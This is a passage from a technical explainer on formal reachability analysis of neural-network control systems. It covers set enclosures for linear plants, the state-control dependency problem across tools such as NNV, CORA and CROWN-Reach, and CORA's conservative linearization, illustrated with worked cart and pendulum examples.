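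$$\sum_{i \ge 2} \left(t^i - t\,r^{i-1}\right)\frac{A^i}{i!}\,x_0.$$

Each factor in parentheses is zero at both ends of the step and negative in between. Its lowest value occurs at $t = i^{-1/(i-1)}\,r$. Replacing each factor with the whole interval from this lowest value to zero gives a matrix of intervals,

$$F = \sum_{i=2}^{p} \left[\left(i^{\frac{-i}{i-1}} - i^{\frac{-1}{i-1}}\right)r^i,\; 0\right]\frac{A^i}{i!} + E(r),$$

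where every entry of $E(r)$ is an interval, symmetric about zero, that covers the error from cutting off the series. The enclosure for the whole step is

$$R([0,r]) = \mathrm{CH}\left(R(0) \cup e^{Ar}R(0)\right) \oplus F\,R(0),$$

where CH stands for the convex hull and $\oplus$ for the Minkowski sum. The first term of $F$ is $[-r^2/8,\, 0]\,A^2$. Since $A^2x_0$ is the second derivative of the state at the start, this is the $ch^2/8$ rule again, now for sets and with higher-order corrections.

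The control can enter the enclosure in two ways. Althoff, Krogh and Stursberg let it vary freely within a set $U$ during the step. They add one more set to the enclosure,

$$P(r) = \bigoplus_{i=0}^{p} \frac{r^{i+1}}{(i+1)!}\,A^i B\,U \;\oplus\; r\,E(r)\,|BU|,$$

where $|BU|$ lists the largest absolute value of each coordinate of $BU$. This covers every moment of the step if $U$ contains zero. A control signal can then be zero at first and act only for the last part of the step, so everything the control can do in a shorter time is already in $P(r)$. If $U$ doesn't contain zero, as when a network can only command braking, the formula needs a correction.

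When the control is held, the tool can use the extended system, with $M$ in place of $A$, and needs neither $P(r)$ nor the correction. *Reachable Set Computation for Uncertain Time-Varying Linear Systems* (Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh, 2011) uses a similar transformation in a proof, absorbing the input into a larger matrix. For the cart with acceleration −2, the starting point is $(x, v, u) = (0, 1, -2)$. With $r = 1$, the end point is $(0, -1, -2)$, so the convex hull is a line segment on which the position is zero. Because $M^3$ is zero, $F$ consists only of $[-\tfrac18, 0]\,M^2$, which adds the interval from 0 to 0.25 to the position when applied to the starting point. The enclosure therefore includes the violation, which occurs between the two samples, and its upper bound of 0.25 is exactly the cart's highest position.

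That bound is exact only because the line is flat. With two steps of half a second, the enlargement is a quarter as large, 0.0625, but the tool adds it to a hull that already reaches 0.25, so the bound rises to 0.3125. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the bound is 0.2525. Halving the step can therefore loosen a bound, although the error approaches zero as the step shrinks. Althoff, Le Guernic and Krogh note that if the tool caps the number of generators, it has to simplify the sets, and then smaller steps can't make the error arbitrarily small.

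For linear plants, the enlargement doesn't have to compound, because the next period can start from the time-point set, which isn't enlarged. The matrices $e^{Mr}$ and $F$ stay the same throughout the run, so checking whole intervals adds little work beyond handling the larger sets.

### What NNV does with linear plants

NNV has two classes for linear plants. `DLinearODE` takes the matrices of a discrete-time model, $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$, and applies them unchanged. The user may obtain these matrices by exact discretization, an Euler approximation or a fit to data, and NNV has no way to detect which. In the emergency braking study, for instance, Tran and colleagues fitted the car's model to data from a driving simulator. `LinearODE` takes the continuous-time matrices, and NNV computes how the plant advances between sampling instants. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) still lists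 linear plants in both discrete and continuous time among the tool's features.

In `LinearODE`, `controlPeriod` sets the time between updates by the network, and `numReachSteps` sets the number of steps into which NNV divides each period. The example in NNV's documentation uses a period of 0.1 seconds and two steps, so the integration step is 0.05 seconds.

For a linear plant, increasing `numReachSteps` adds instants at which to check safety, but it doesn't make the set at the next sampling instant more accurate. Two exact half-steps give the same result as one full step, because $e^{Ah/2}e^{Ah/2} = e^{Ah}$. The extra checks help, but not reliably. If the cart that rises to 0.25 and returns has a position limit of 0.24, two steps per period reveal the violation because they include the peak. Three steps miss it because they include only the times 1/3 and 2/3, when the position is 0.222.

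This matters only if NNV checks instants rather than whole intervals, and the evidence suggests that it does. NNV's *Control Systems*, a tutorial, describes the results as reachable sets "at each time step", and its sample safety check loops over only these sets. The documented settings for `LinearODE` include none for controlling an enlargement, whereas the class for nonlinear plants has settings for the Taylor order and the size of the zonotopes. NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial on networks that contain differential equations, lists a "direct" method for linear equations that uses the matrix exponential, and describes it as exact. That description fits time-point sets but not time-interval sets, because trajectories usually curve and a single star with a linear predicate can't follow a curve exactly.

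Tran and colleagues trace star sets to the simulation-based verification of large linear systems. Bak and Duggirala's paper belongs to this line of work, and Bak also co-wrote the NNV paper. Bak and Duggirala define the *simulation-equivalent reachable set* as all states that a fixed-step simulation can encounter, for any starting state and any control that is constant within each step. They call a system safe if this set contains no unsafe states, even if the system enters an unsafe state between steps. They chose this definition partly because it yields concrete counterexamples. When the analysis finds an unsafe state, it also gives the starting state and controls that lead there, which an ordinary simulation can confirm. The approach also scales well, and they used it to analyse a system with 10,914 dimensions.

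In their table of features, Tran and colleagues list exact analysis only for discrete time and put continuous time under over-approximate analysis. This could mean that NNV encloses whole intervals for linear plants too, but it could equally reflect the nonlinear plants in the same column, which NNV passes to CORA. The documentation describes no interval enclosure for linear plants, so the cautious reading of a "safe" verdict is that the plant is safe at the sampling instants and at the ends of the steps in between.

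A user can often rule out violations between steps by hand. In the cruise example, the gap between the cars minus 1.4 times the follower's speed must stay at or above 10 metres. The second derivative of this quantity is $a_{\text{lead}} + 1.8\,a_{\text{ego}} - 2.8\,u$, where "ego" is the following car. If the accelerations and commands all lie between −5 and 5 m/s², its absolute value is at most 28. The accelerations can't leave that range between instants, because each car's acceleration always moves towards its command. With steps of 0.05 seconds, the quantity can therefore fall at most $28 \times 0.05^2/8$ metres, or about 9 millimetres, below the lower of its values at two neighbouring instants. If NNV proves the requirement at every step with more than 9 millimetres to spare, it holds at every moment. When the margin is too small or the steps are too long, the user can instead turn to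 a tool that computes time-interval sets, such as CORA.

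## How is the link between state and control kept or lost?

A network computes each control from one particular state. The exact update for linear plants, with its matrices $A_d$ and $B_d$, therefore applies only when each state is paired with the control computed from it. A tool that does not preserve this pairing can compute a reachable set that is far too large, even for a very simple loop.

### What a lost link costs

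For the plant $x' = u$ with a control period of one second and a network that computes $u = -0.5x$, the next state is $x + u = 0.5x$. If the state starts between −1 and 1, the true reachable set halves in width at every step, and its half-width is about 0.001 after ten steps.

Now suppose the plant analysis receives only the set of states, $[-1, 1]$, and the set of controls, $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Their Minkowski sum is $[-1.5, 1.5]$. The computed set grows by half at every step, while the true loop converges to zero. After ten steps the computed set has a half-width of about 58, so it is 59,000 times too wide.

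A better network analysis wouldn't help, because $[-0.5, 0.5]$ is already the exact set of outputs. The error arises when that set is passed to the plant analysis. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) call this the dependency problem in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*. It affects interval arithmetic and any other set operation that doesn't track where its inputs came from.

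For a plant $x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k$ with feedback $u_k = -gx_k$, the true set scales by $|a - bg|$ per step. If the analysis loses the link between $x_k$ and $u_k$, the computed set scales by $|a| + |bg|$ instead. Feedback can therefore only make the computed set larger than it would be without feedback, and if $|a| \ge 1$, the computed set never shrinks, however good the controller is.

Without the link, the centre of the set still moves correctly. If $x$ lies between 9 and 11 in the example above, the controls lie between −5.5 and −4.5. The computed next set runs from 3.5 to 6.5 and the true one from 4.5 to 5.5, so both are centred at 5. The analysis can follow where the controller steers the plant, but it does not capture how the controller brings neighbouring trajectories together.

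Splitting the starting set reduces the error, because a narrower set of states produces a narrower set of controls. But each piece still grows by half at every step. To keep the half-width below 0.01 after ten steps, a tool would have to cut the interval from −1 to 1 into about 6,400 pieces. A second coordinate with the same behaviour would square the number of pieces.

### Stars with shared coefficients

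In their 2019 paper, Tran and colleagues keep the link by describing states and controls with the same coefficients. They represent the state set as a star with centre $c$, a matrix $V$ whose columns are the basis vectors, and a predicate $P$. Each state is $x = c + V\alpha$ for some coefficient vector $\alpha$ that satisfies $P$. In the exact star method, the network's weights and biases change only the centre and the basis vectors. When a ReLU neuron splits the star, each part gains one inequality in its predicate, and the neuron's output is set to zero in the part where its input is negative.

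Each output star therefore has the form $u = c' + V'\alpha$ with a predicate $P'$. The coefficients $\alpha$ are still those of the state, and $P'$ contains all of $P$ plus the inequalities from the cuts. So $P'$ describes exactly those states for which the network uses this particular linear formula. If $A$ and $B$ are the matrices of the discrete-time plant, the next state is

$$Ax + Bu = (Ac + Bc') + (AV + BV')\,\alpha, \qquad \alpha \text{ satisfies } P'.$$

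This is again a star, with centre $Ac + Bc'$, basis $AV + BV'$ and the control star's predicate. In the opening example, $V = 1$ and $V' = -0.5$, so the new basis is 0.5 and the set correctly shrinks to half its size. The tool adds the basis vectors column by column, whereas a Minkowski sum would list them side by side with separate coefficients.

This example shows what happens when a neuron splits the set. A cart's acceleration is the control $u$, the control period is one second, and the cart's position $x$ and speed $v$ both start between −1 and 1. The network computes $u = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so it brakes only when $x > 0$. The starting star has $x = \alpha_1$ and $v = \alpha_2$. The neuron's input $\alpha_1$ can have either sign, so there are two cases.

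If $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, the cart brakes with $u = -\alpha_1$. Then $V' = (-1 \;\; 0)$, and the new basis is

$$AV + BV' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The next position is $\tfrac12\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and the next speed is $\alpha_2 - \alpha_1$, with $\alpha_1$ between 0 and 1.

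If $\alpha_1$ is between −1 and 0, the cart coasts with $u = 0$. Its next position is $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$ and its speed remains $\alpha_2$.

Together, the two stars cover positions from −2 to 1.5. Without the link between state and control, the analysis would also have to include a cart that starts at position 1 with speed 1 and doesn't brake, which would reach position 2. That case never occurs, because the network always brakes at position 1.

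The update is exact because a single choice of $\alpha$ determines the state, its control and the next state. Within one output star, every neuron has a fixed sign, so the network is a linear function of the state, and the plant is linear too. Every starting state belongs to one of the stars, and every point in a star comes from a real starting state. Because $\alpha$ keeps its meaning from one period to the next, an unsafe point found after 50 steps can be traced back to the starting state that leads to it.

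This argument needs a network that is linear on each piece and a plant that is linear in discrete time. It doesn't cover networks with sigmoid neurons, whose output follows a smooth S-shaped curve that isn't linear on any piece. The argument still allows disturbances such as wind. Wind doesn't depend on the state, so a Minkowski sum, which gives it separate coefficients, is the right way to add it.

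### Exact and approximate schemes

The computation the exact scheme needs grows with the number of stars. In the cart example, the braking star covers positions from −1 to 1.5 and the coasting star covers −2 to 1. Both contain position 0, so the neuron cuts each again at the next step. If every star split in two at every step, there would be 1,024 stars after ten steps and about $10^{15}$ after 50. Growth is often slower because small stars tend to lie on one side of most cuts. A tool can also process the stars in parallel.

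After every step, the approximate scheme merges the stars into one interval hull with new coefficients. The next control set shares these coefficients, which preserves the link between state and control within each period. However, the hull discards the link between the state's coordinates.

That loss can be just as serious. Suppose a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees per period, as the oscillator $x'' = -x$ does if the period is about 0.785 seconds. A square of states stays the same size as it rotates, but the axis-aligned box needed to enclose it after one step is $\sqrt2$ times as wide. The next step rotates that larger box. After ten steps, the box is 32 times as wide as the original square and has 1,024 times its area.

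Shorter periods make this worse. Over one full turn, eight hulls 45 degrees apart enlarge the box 16-fold, while 80 hulls 4.5 degrees apart enlarge it about 335-fold. This accumulation of error from repeated enclosure is called the wrapping effect.

A hull isn't the only way to avoid many stars. The approximate star method can enclose the neuron's output in a triangle instead of cutting the set. For the cart, it introduces a new coefficient $\alpha_3$ for the output of the ReLU, with

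$$\alpha_3 \ge 0, \qquad \alpha_3 \ge \alpha_1, \qquad \alpha_3 \le \tfrac12(\alpha_1 + 1).$$

The control is $-\alpha_3$, and these inequalities relate it to the state. They allow only the true value, $\alpha_3 = 1$, when $\alpha_1 = 1$, but any $\alpha_3$ from 0 to 0.5 when $\alpha_1 = 0$. The next table compares the resulting sets after one step of the cart.

| Next set | Area | Positions | Speeds |
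|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact stars | 5 | −2 to 1.5 | −2 to 1 |
| One star, neuron enclosed in a triangle | 5.5 | −2 to 1.5 | −2 to 1 |
| Minkowski sum, link lost | 7 | −2.5 to 2 | −2 to 1 |
| Interval hull of the exact stars | 10.5 | −2 to 1.5 | −2 to 1 |

The hull has the largest area but gives exact bounds on position and speed for this step. The bounds become looser in later steps because the hull also contains combinations of position and speed that the cart can't reach, and the next step includes them among its starting states.

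### The emergency-braking experiment

Tran and colleagues tested both schemes in 2019 on a simulated car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning in the CARLA driving simulator. The car approached at 90 to 100 km/h, and the controller took over when the car detected the obstacle about 100 metres ahead. Training penalised collisions and stopping too early. In one test run, the car started braking at 97.3 metres and stopped 1.88 metres from the obstacle after 8.5 seconds.

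For the analysis, they identified a linear model of the car with time steps of $\Delta t = 1/15$ second:

$$d_{k+1} = d_k - \Delta t\,v_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + \Delta t\,u_k,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed and $u$ the acceleration. This has the form of a forward Euler step. While the car brakes, the model uses the higher speed from the start of each step, so it puts the car slightly too close to the obstacle. Over a full stop from 25.5 m/s, the difference is about 0.85 metres, on the safe side.

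The loop contains two networks. The controller, with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, turns distance and speed into a brake command. A second network with 80 neurons turns the brake command and the speed into an acceleration. An analysis can therefore lose the link between speed and brake command at the first network, and the link between state and acceleration at the second.

The researchers compared the star schemes with an interval method and with a polyhedron method that several of them had helped develop. The polyhedron method can compute a network's output set exactly, but it loses the relation between outputs and inputs. The starting distances ranged from 97 to 97.5 metres and the speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. The error measure was the largest difference between a method's bounds and those of the exact star scheme.

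With the polyhedron and interval methods, the error grew rapidly after only two steps. With the approximate star scheme, it was almost zero for 45 steps and very small for the last five. So an exact output set was of little use without the link between state and control, while the interval hulls added almost no error.

The form of the plant probably explains why the hulls add so little over-approximation. Without control, a higher speed always means a shorter distance at the next step, and the dynamics involve no rotation. The extreme starting speeds produce the widest range of distances after many steps, and using a new box at each step gives the same range. The result is therefore weak evidence about plants that oscillate.

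The exact scheme slowed down as the number of stars grew, taking 12 seconds for the first five steps and 299 seconds for the last ten. Still, the number of stars grew far more slowly than if it had doubled at every step.

The star analysis proved that for 60 steps, or four seconds, the car always had enough time left to stop with full braking. The polyhedron method couldn't prove this. Tran and colleagues then raised the starting speed until the proof failed, using 50 steps. The highest starting speeds they could prove safe were 26 m/s for distances of 90 to 100 metres, 15 m/s for 50 to 60 metres and 4 m/s for 10 to 20 metres. They present these limits as the entire safe region, but the true region may be larger.

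### Joint sets for nonlinear plants

If the plant is nonlinear, there are no matrices $A$ and $B$ to combine the basis vectors. The link can still be kept if the starting set of the extended system pairs each state with its own control. For the first example, $u = -0.5x$, the joint set of these pairs is a line segment from $(-1, 0.5)$ to $(1, -0.5)$. The Cartesian product of the two separate sets is the rectangle around that segment, two units wide and one unit high. A plant analysis that starts from the rectangle has lost the link before the first integration step.

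Kochdumper and colleagues build a joint set from polynomial zonotopes. These resemble zonotopes, but products and powers of the factors can also multiply a generator, so the sets can be curved. The network analysis replaces each neuron with a quadratic function plus an error interval, and expresses the controls in the same factors as the states. The tool then stacks the state and control sets while preserving their shared factors. Kochdumper and colleagues call this a Cartesian product, but unlike the usual one, it keeps states paired with their controls. For $x = \alpha$ and $u = -0.5\alpha$, it yields the segment $u = -0.5x$.

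How well the link is kept depends on the function that replaces the network. For inputs between −1 and 1, the quadratic $\tfrac14(x+1)^2$ is never below the ReLU function and exceeds it by at most 0.25, so it gives an enclosure of width 0.25. The standard linear enclosure for zonotopes runs from $\tfrac12 x$ to $\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12$, a width of 0.5, which is twice as wide.

A loose enclosing function can cancel much of the benefit of keeping the link. With the linear enclosure and shared factors, the cart's next set is a zonotope of area 6.5, only slightly smaller than the 7 without the link. It limits the position to 1.75 instead of 2, but allows speeds of up to 1.5 instead of 1, because the enclosure includes small forward accelerations that the network never outputs. Neither set contains the other, so keeping an approximate link isn't always better than dropping it and using the exact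 range of controls.

In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove that no polynomial zonotope equals the set of pairs $(x, \sigma(x))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $x$ runs over an interval. The reason is that finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities can describe any polynomial zonotope but not the sigmoid's curve. A tool that uses polynomial zonotopes must therefore approximate each sigmoid in the network with a polynomial plus an error term, and only the polynomial preserves the link between state and control.

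The choice of polynomial matters most for wide sets. A Taylor polynomial fits the function closely around one point. For the standard sigmoid expanded around zero, raising the degree shrinks the error toward zero only for inputs within $\pi$ of zero, and makes it worse beyond that. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval and have no such limit.

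### Linear links in Taylor-model tools

Many tools settle for a linear link. If CROWN's lower and upper linear bounds for a network have the same slope $W$, then

$$F(x) = Wx + b + e,$$

where $e$ lies in a known interval. The term $Wx$ says how the control follows the state, and only $e$ is independent of it. For $u = -0.5x$ the error is zero, and the computed set shrinks exactly as the true one does.

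Sasaki and colleagues describe the tool CROWN-Reach as combining such linear bounds symbolically with the Taylor models of the plant's states, so that the controls become functions of the same variables as the states. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* instead states that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, typically connect the two analyses through intervals, for example by converting a Taylor model to a box before running CROWN.

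Both accounts could be true. A tool can compute the linear bounds over a box, which makes them looser, and still insert the Taylor model into the resulting linear function. It would then lose the links between state coordinates when it bounds the network, but keep the link from state to control. A paper on the CROWN-Reach algorithm was still in preparation in 2026, so the details remain unclear.

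DiffReach, the tool introduced in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability*, writes the state as $c + Az + r$, where $z$ contains the shared variables and $r$ is an error, and treats this formula as an extra first layer of the network. CROWN can then bound the control with linear functions of $z$, without first enclosing the state in a box.

For plants in discrete time, a tool can skip the hand-over between network and plant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, treats the two as a single function $g(x) = f(x, F(x))$ and bounds its output, which keeps the link between state and control within each step. But the set passed between steps is typically a box or a polytope, and with a box, a plant that rotates the state would again cause the wrapping effect.

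Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, concentrate on the conversion between set types. Their method, which JuliaReach uses, describes the plant's states with Taylor models and analyses the network with zonotopes. To convert a Taylor model into a zonotope, it keeps the linear terms and encloses everything else in a box. One coordinate in their example is

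$$0.6x_1^2 - 0.5x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 1.7,$$

with both variables between −1 and 1. The squared term lies between 0 and 0.6, so the method replaces it with 0.3 plus an independent error of up to 0.3 either way. The terms $-0.5x_1$ and $0.4x_2$ survive, along with the relation to other coordinates that contain $x_1$ and $x_2$. After the network step, the tool converts only the controls back. It takes the states from the original Taylor model, squared terms included, so the conversion adds no error to them.

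This preserves the dependence between state coordinates but, as Trapiello and colleagues point out, loses the dependence between the network's input and output. The new control polynomials have their own variables, so in the example $u = -0.5x$, the computed set would still grow by half at every step.

Even so, the method was the first to analyse all the benchmarks in the 2021 ARCH-COMP category for neural network controllers. Of the six problems that Schilling and colleagues present in detail, four needed no splitting. On a car-like model with 50 control periods, they split the starting set into 24 pieces and proved the requirement. NNV, which loses dependencies when it passes sets to CORA, ran out of memory on this problem, and its partial results quickly became loose. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because the tools also analyse the plant differently, but it suggests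 that links between state coordinates can matter a lot even when the link to the control is missing.

A link can also disappear later, when a tool simplifies its sets. Trapiello and colleagues give each factor a permanent identifier, which identifies it in the state, the control and all later sets. The list of factors grows with every step, so they replace the least important factors with a new independent one. This removes the links that the replaced factors carried. Their method applies to discrete-time plants.

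DiffReach uses a linear link between state and control in continuous time, and its results show the limits of such a link over a long time horizon. When the horizon for a quadrotor with a neural network controller was extended to five times its original length, the computed set became infinitely large in 42% of runs. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%. Among the runs that stayed finite, the median volume was still about six times that of a set estimated from sampled trajectories.

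## How does CORA enclose a nonlinear plant with a linear one?

Gravity acts on a pendulum through the sine of its angle, so no matrices $A_d$ and $B_d$ carry its state from one sampling instant to the next. CORA handles such plants with conservative linearization. For each short integration step, it replaces the plant with a linear one and adds a set that contains every error the replacement can cause. The methods for linear plants then apply, and the result still encloses the true plant. NNV's results for nonlinear plants also depend on this linearization.

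*Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* (Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, 2008) introduced the method. Some earlier methods divided the state space into fixed regions and used one simple plant per region. With ten segments per coordinate, a six-dimensional plant needs a million regions. The 2008 method linearizes only around the current reachable set and chooses a new linear plant at every step.

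### The linear part and the remainder

Let $z = (x, u)$ be the state and the control stacked into one vector, and let $z^*$ be the point at which the tool linearizes. Taylor's theorem gives, for each entry $f_i$ of the plant's right-hand side,

$$f_i(z) = f_i(z^*) + \nabla f_i(z^*)^T (z - z^*) + \tfrac12 (z - z^*)^T J_i(\xi)\,(z - z^*).$$

The first two terms, taken over all entries of $f$, form the linear plant $f(z^*) + A(x - x^*) + B(u - u^*)$, where $A$ and $B$ contain the first derivatives of $f$ at $z^*$. The last term is the Lagrange remainder, where $J_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f_i$ and $\xi$ is some point on the straight line between $z^*$ and $z$.

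This equation is exact. The theorem guarantees that a suitable $\xi$ exists on the line but doesn't determine its position, so the tool has to allow for every $\xi$ in the set. The theorem requires $f$ to have second derivatives.

Take a pendulum with angle $x_1$ and angular velocity $x_2$:

$$x_1' = x_2, \qquad x_2' = -9.81 \sin x_1 + u.$$

Linearized at an angle of 0.5 radians, the second equation becomes $x_2' = -4.70 - 8.61\,(x_1 - 0.5) + u$. The first equation is already linear, so it has no remainder. In the second, the only non-zero second derivative is $9.81 \sin x_1$.

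### A bound on the remainder

Suppose a zonotope with centre $c$ and generators $g_1, \dots, g_p$ contains all values that $z$ can take during the step. In each coordinate, $z$ is then at most

$$\gamma = |c - z^*| + |g_1| + \dots + |g_p|$$

away from $z^*$, with absolute values taken entry by entry. Replacing every factor of the remainder with its largest absolute value gives the bound in the 2008 paper:

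$$\hat L_i = \tfrac12\, \gamma^T \max|J_i|\, \gamma.$$

To find $\max|J_i|$, CORA encloses the zonotope in its interval hull and evaluates the second derivatives with interval arithmetic. The linearization error in coordinate $i$ then lies between $-\hat L_i$ and $\hat L_i$.

If the pendulum's angle stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and $z^*$ is at 0.5, then $\gamma = 0.1$. The second derivative is at most $9.81 \sin 0.6 = 5.54$, so the error bound is $\tfrac12 \times 0.1^2 \times 5.54$, or about 0.028. For angles between 0.3 and 0.7, $\gamma$ is 0.2 and the second derivative is at most 6.32, which gives a bound of about 0.126. Doubling the width of the set therefore makes the bound about 4.5 times as large. A factor of four comes from the square of $\gamma$, and the rest from the larger second derivative.

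CORA bounds the error in each coordinate separately. An older method by Han and Krogh applied the largest error in any coordinate to all of them, which Althoff and colleagues wanted to avoid. For the pendulum, an error of 0.028 in the velocity equation alone can shift the angle by only 0.000035 radians in a 0.05-second step. If CORA also added 0.028 to the angle equation, which has no error, the angle could shift by a further 0.0014 radians, 40 times as much.

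The bound is still looser than it needs to be. For angles between 0.4 and 0.6, the true error lies between 0 and 0.025. It is never negative because the second derivative is positive over the whole range. The bound uses absolute values, which discard this sign, so the resulting interval is −0.028 to 0.028, more than twice as wide as the true one.

*Report on Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Compositional Verification* (Althoff, El-Guindy and colleagues, 2015) recovers most of this loss by keeping the generators in the calculation. In the pendulum, $x_1 - 0.5 = 0.1\beta$ with $\beta$ between −1 and 1, so the square is $0.01\beta^2$, which can't be negative. The second derivative ranges from 3.82 to 5.54, or 4.68 ± 0.86. The fixed part, 4.68, contributes an error between 0 and 0.0234, and the uncertain part, ±0.86, contributes at most 0.0043 in either direction, so the total error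 lies between −0.0043 and 0.0277. This method produces a set with more generators. A zonotope with 20 generators gives an error set with up to 230, plus the intervals for the uncertain part.

### Choosing the linearization point

The simple bound is smallest when $z^*$ is the centre $c$ of the set. The term $|c - z^*|$ is then zero, which minimizes $\gamma$, and $\max|J_i|$ doesn't depend on $z^*$ because it is the maximum over the whole set. Linearizing the pendulum at 0.4 instead of 0.5 would double $\gamma$ and raise the bound from 0.028 to 0.111.

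The difficulty is that $c$ is the centre of all states that the plant visits during the step, and the tool doesn't know these until it has a linear plant to work with. It therefore estimates the centre. It takes the centre $\hat c$ of the set at the start of the step and moves it forward by half a step of length $r$ with the plant's own rate of change:

$$x^* = \hat c + \tfrac{r}{2} f(\hat c, u^*).$$

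For the control, $u^*$ is the centre of the control set.

Suppose the pendulum's angle starts between 0.4 and 0.6 and the pendulum swings at about 1 radian per second. After a step of 0.05 seconds, the angle is between 0.45 and 0.65, so the set for the whole step covers 0.4 to 0.65. The half-step puts $x_1^*$ at 0.525, the middle of this range. Using 0.5 instead would make the error bound 44% larger. A poor estimate makes the result looser but not wrong, because $\gamma$ includes the distance between $z^*$ and the true centre. $z^*$ only has to lie inside the set, so that every $\xi$ does too.

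### The error depends on the set, and the set on the error

The bound on the linearization error depends on which states the plant visits during the step, but those states depend in turn on the error, which pushes the plant away from the path of the linear one. Althoff (2010), in *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, calls this process self-energizing because a larger set of states causes a larger error, which enlarges the set again.

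CORA gets out of the circle by assuming an error and then checking the assumption. Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues describe the current procedure in *Manual v2026*, the edition for the release that the CORA website dates to October 2025. For a linear replacement, each integration step runs as follows:

1. Linearize the plant at $z^*$.
2. Guess a set $\bar L$ of linearization errors.
3. Enclose all states that the linear plant can visit during the step if the error takes any values in $\bar L$. Call this enclosure $\bar R$.
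4. Bound the remainder over $\bar R$ and the control set. The result is the computed error set $L$.
5. If $L$ isn't contained in $\bar L$, enlarge $\bar L$ and return to point 3. If several enlargements fail, split the set from which the step started and treat the parts separately.
6. If $L$ is contained in $\bar L$, accept it and compute the reachable set again with $L$, which is the tighter of the two.

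The check in point 6 is sound, though it seems circular because $L$ is only valid on $\bar R$ and $\bar R$ is only valid if the errors stay in $\bar L$. The proof uses a modified plant whose error equals the true error when that lies in $\bar L$, and otherwise takes the nearest value in $\bar L$. The modified error never leaves $\bar L$, so every trajectory of the modified plant stays in $\bar R$ for the whole step. On $\bar R$ the true error lies in $L$, which is part of $\bar L$, so the two errors are equal there and the modified trajectory also solves the original equation. Since the original plant has only one trajectory from each starting state under a given control, this is the true trajectory, and it stays in $\bar R$.

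The plant $x' = x^2$, with an initial state between −1 and 1 and a step length of 0.2, shows how the check works and how it can fail. At $x^* = 0$ both the value and the slope of $x^2$ are zero, so the linear plant's state stays constant and all of the motion counts as error. If CORA assumes errors of at most $e$, the state stays within $1 + 0.2e$ of zero, and the computed error is at most $(1 + 0.2e)^2$.

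- For $e = 1$, the computed error is 1.44, so the guess fails.
- For $e = 2$, the computed error is 1.96, so the guess passes.

With the accepted error of 1.96, the tool concludes that the state stays between −1.39 and 1.39. The true maximum is 1.25.

With a step of 0.3, no guess passes, because a larger $e$ also enlarges the set and the computed error always exceeds the assumed one. This happens even though the trajectory from 1 only reaches 1.43 in that time. Halving the step to 0.15 would make the check succeed. *Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems* (Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and Althoff, 2021) lists the algorithm with a loop that multiplies the guess by a constant factor until it passes, and without splitting. For this plant, such a loop would never end with a fixed step of 0.3.

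### Adding the error to the linear solution

Once the tool has accepted an error set, it treats the error as one more input to a linear plant. The solution of a linear plant is the sum of the parts that the starting state, the control and any other inputs each contribute. The tool can therefore compute the reachable set $R_{\text{lin}}$ of the linear plant without any error, compute the set $R_{\text{err}}$ of everything the error alone can do, and add the two:

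$$R = R_{\text{lin}} \oplus R_{\text{err}}.$$

CORA computes $R_{\text{err}}$ with the formula for a control that varies freely within a step, replacing $BU$ with $L$. This formula is appropriate even if the network's control is constant, because the error changes with the state during the step. $R_{\text{lin}}$ comes from the time-point and time-interval enclosures for linear plants, and CORA adds $R_{\text{err}}$ to both.

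Unlike with a linear plant, the time-point set at the end of each step therefore includes an approximation error, $R_{\text{err}}$, and the next step starts from that set. For the pendulum, with an error bound of 0.028 and steps of 0.05 seconds, each step adds at most 0.0014 radians per second to the velocity in either direction. Halving the step length halves the error added per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total hardly changes as long as the set keeps the same width.

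The Minkowski sum also treats the error as independent of the state, although the state determines it. In the pendulum, the error is almost zero for states near 0.5 and largest for states near 0.4 and 0.6, but the sum gives every state the full range of errors. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis* that the same happens when a linearization algorithm computes more Taylor terms, because it still adds their effect without relating it to the state. The linear plant keeps the first-order dependence on the starting state but treats all higher-order effects as independent uncertainty.

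### Where the control set comes in

The vector $z$ includes the control, so the control set can affect the error bound through $\gamma$ and $J$. The size of this effect depends on how the control appears in the plant's equations.

If the control appears only as $Bu$ with a constant matrix $B$, as in the pendulum and the neural network example in CORA's manual, all second derivatives that involve $u$ are zero. A wide control set then adds nothing to the error directly, but it widens the set of states. Suppose the pendulum's control has a range of ±0.5 and stays constant for half a second. It can then move the angle by up to 0.0625 radians either way, ignoring gravity's response. A range of angles from 0.4 to 0.6 grows to 0.34 to 0.66, and the error bound rises from 0.028 to about 0.080.

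A cart that balances a pole is different. If the control $u$ is the cart's acceleration, and all the mass of the pole sits at its tip, 1 metre above the hinge, then the pole's angle $\theta$ from upright obeys

$$\theta'' = 9.81 \sin\theta - u \cos\theta.$$

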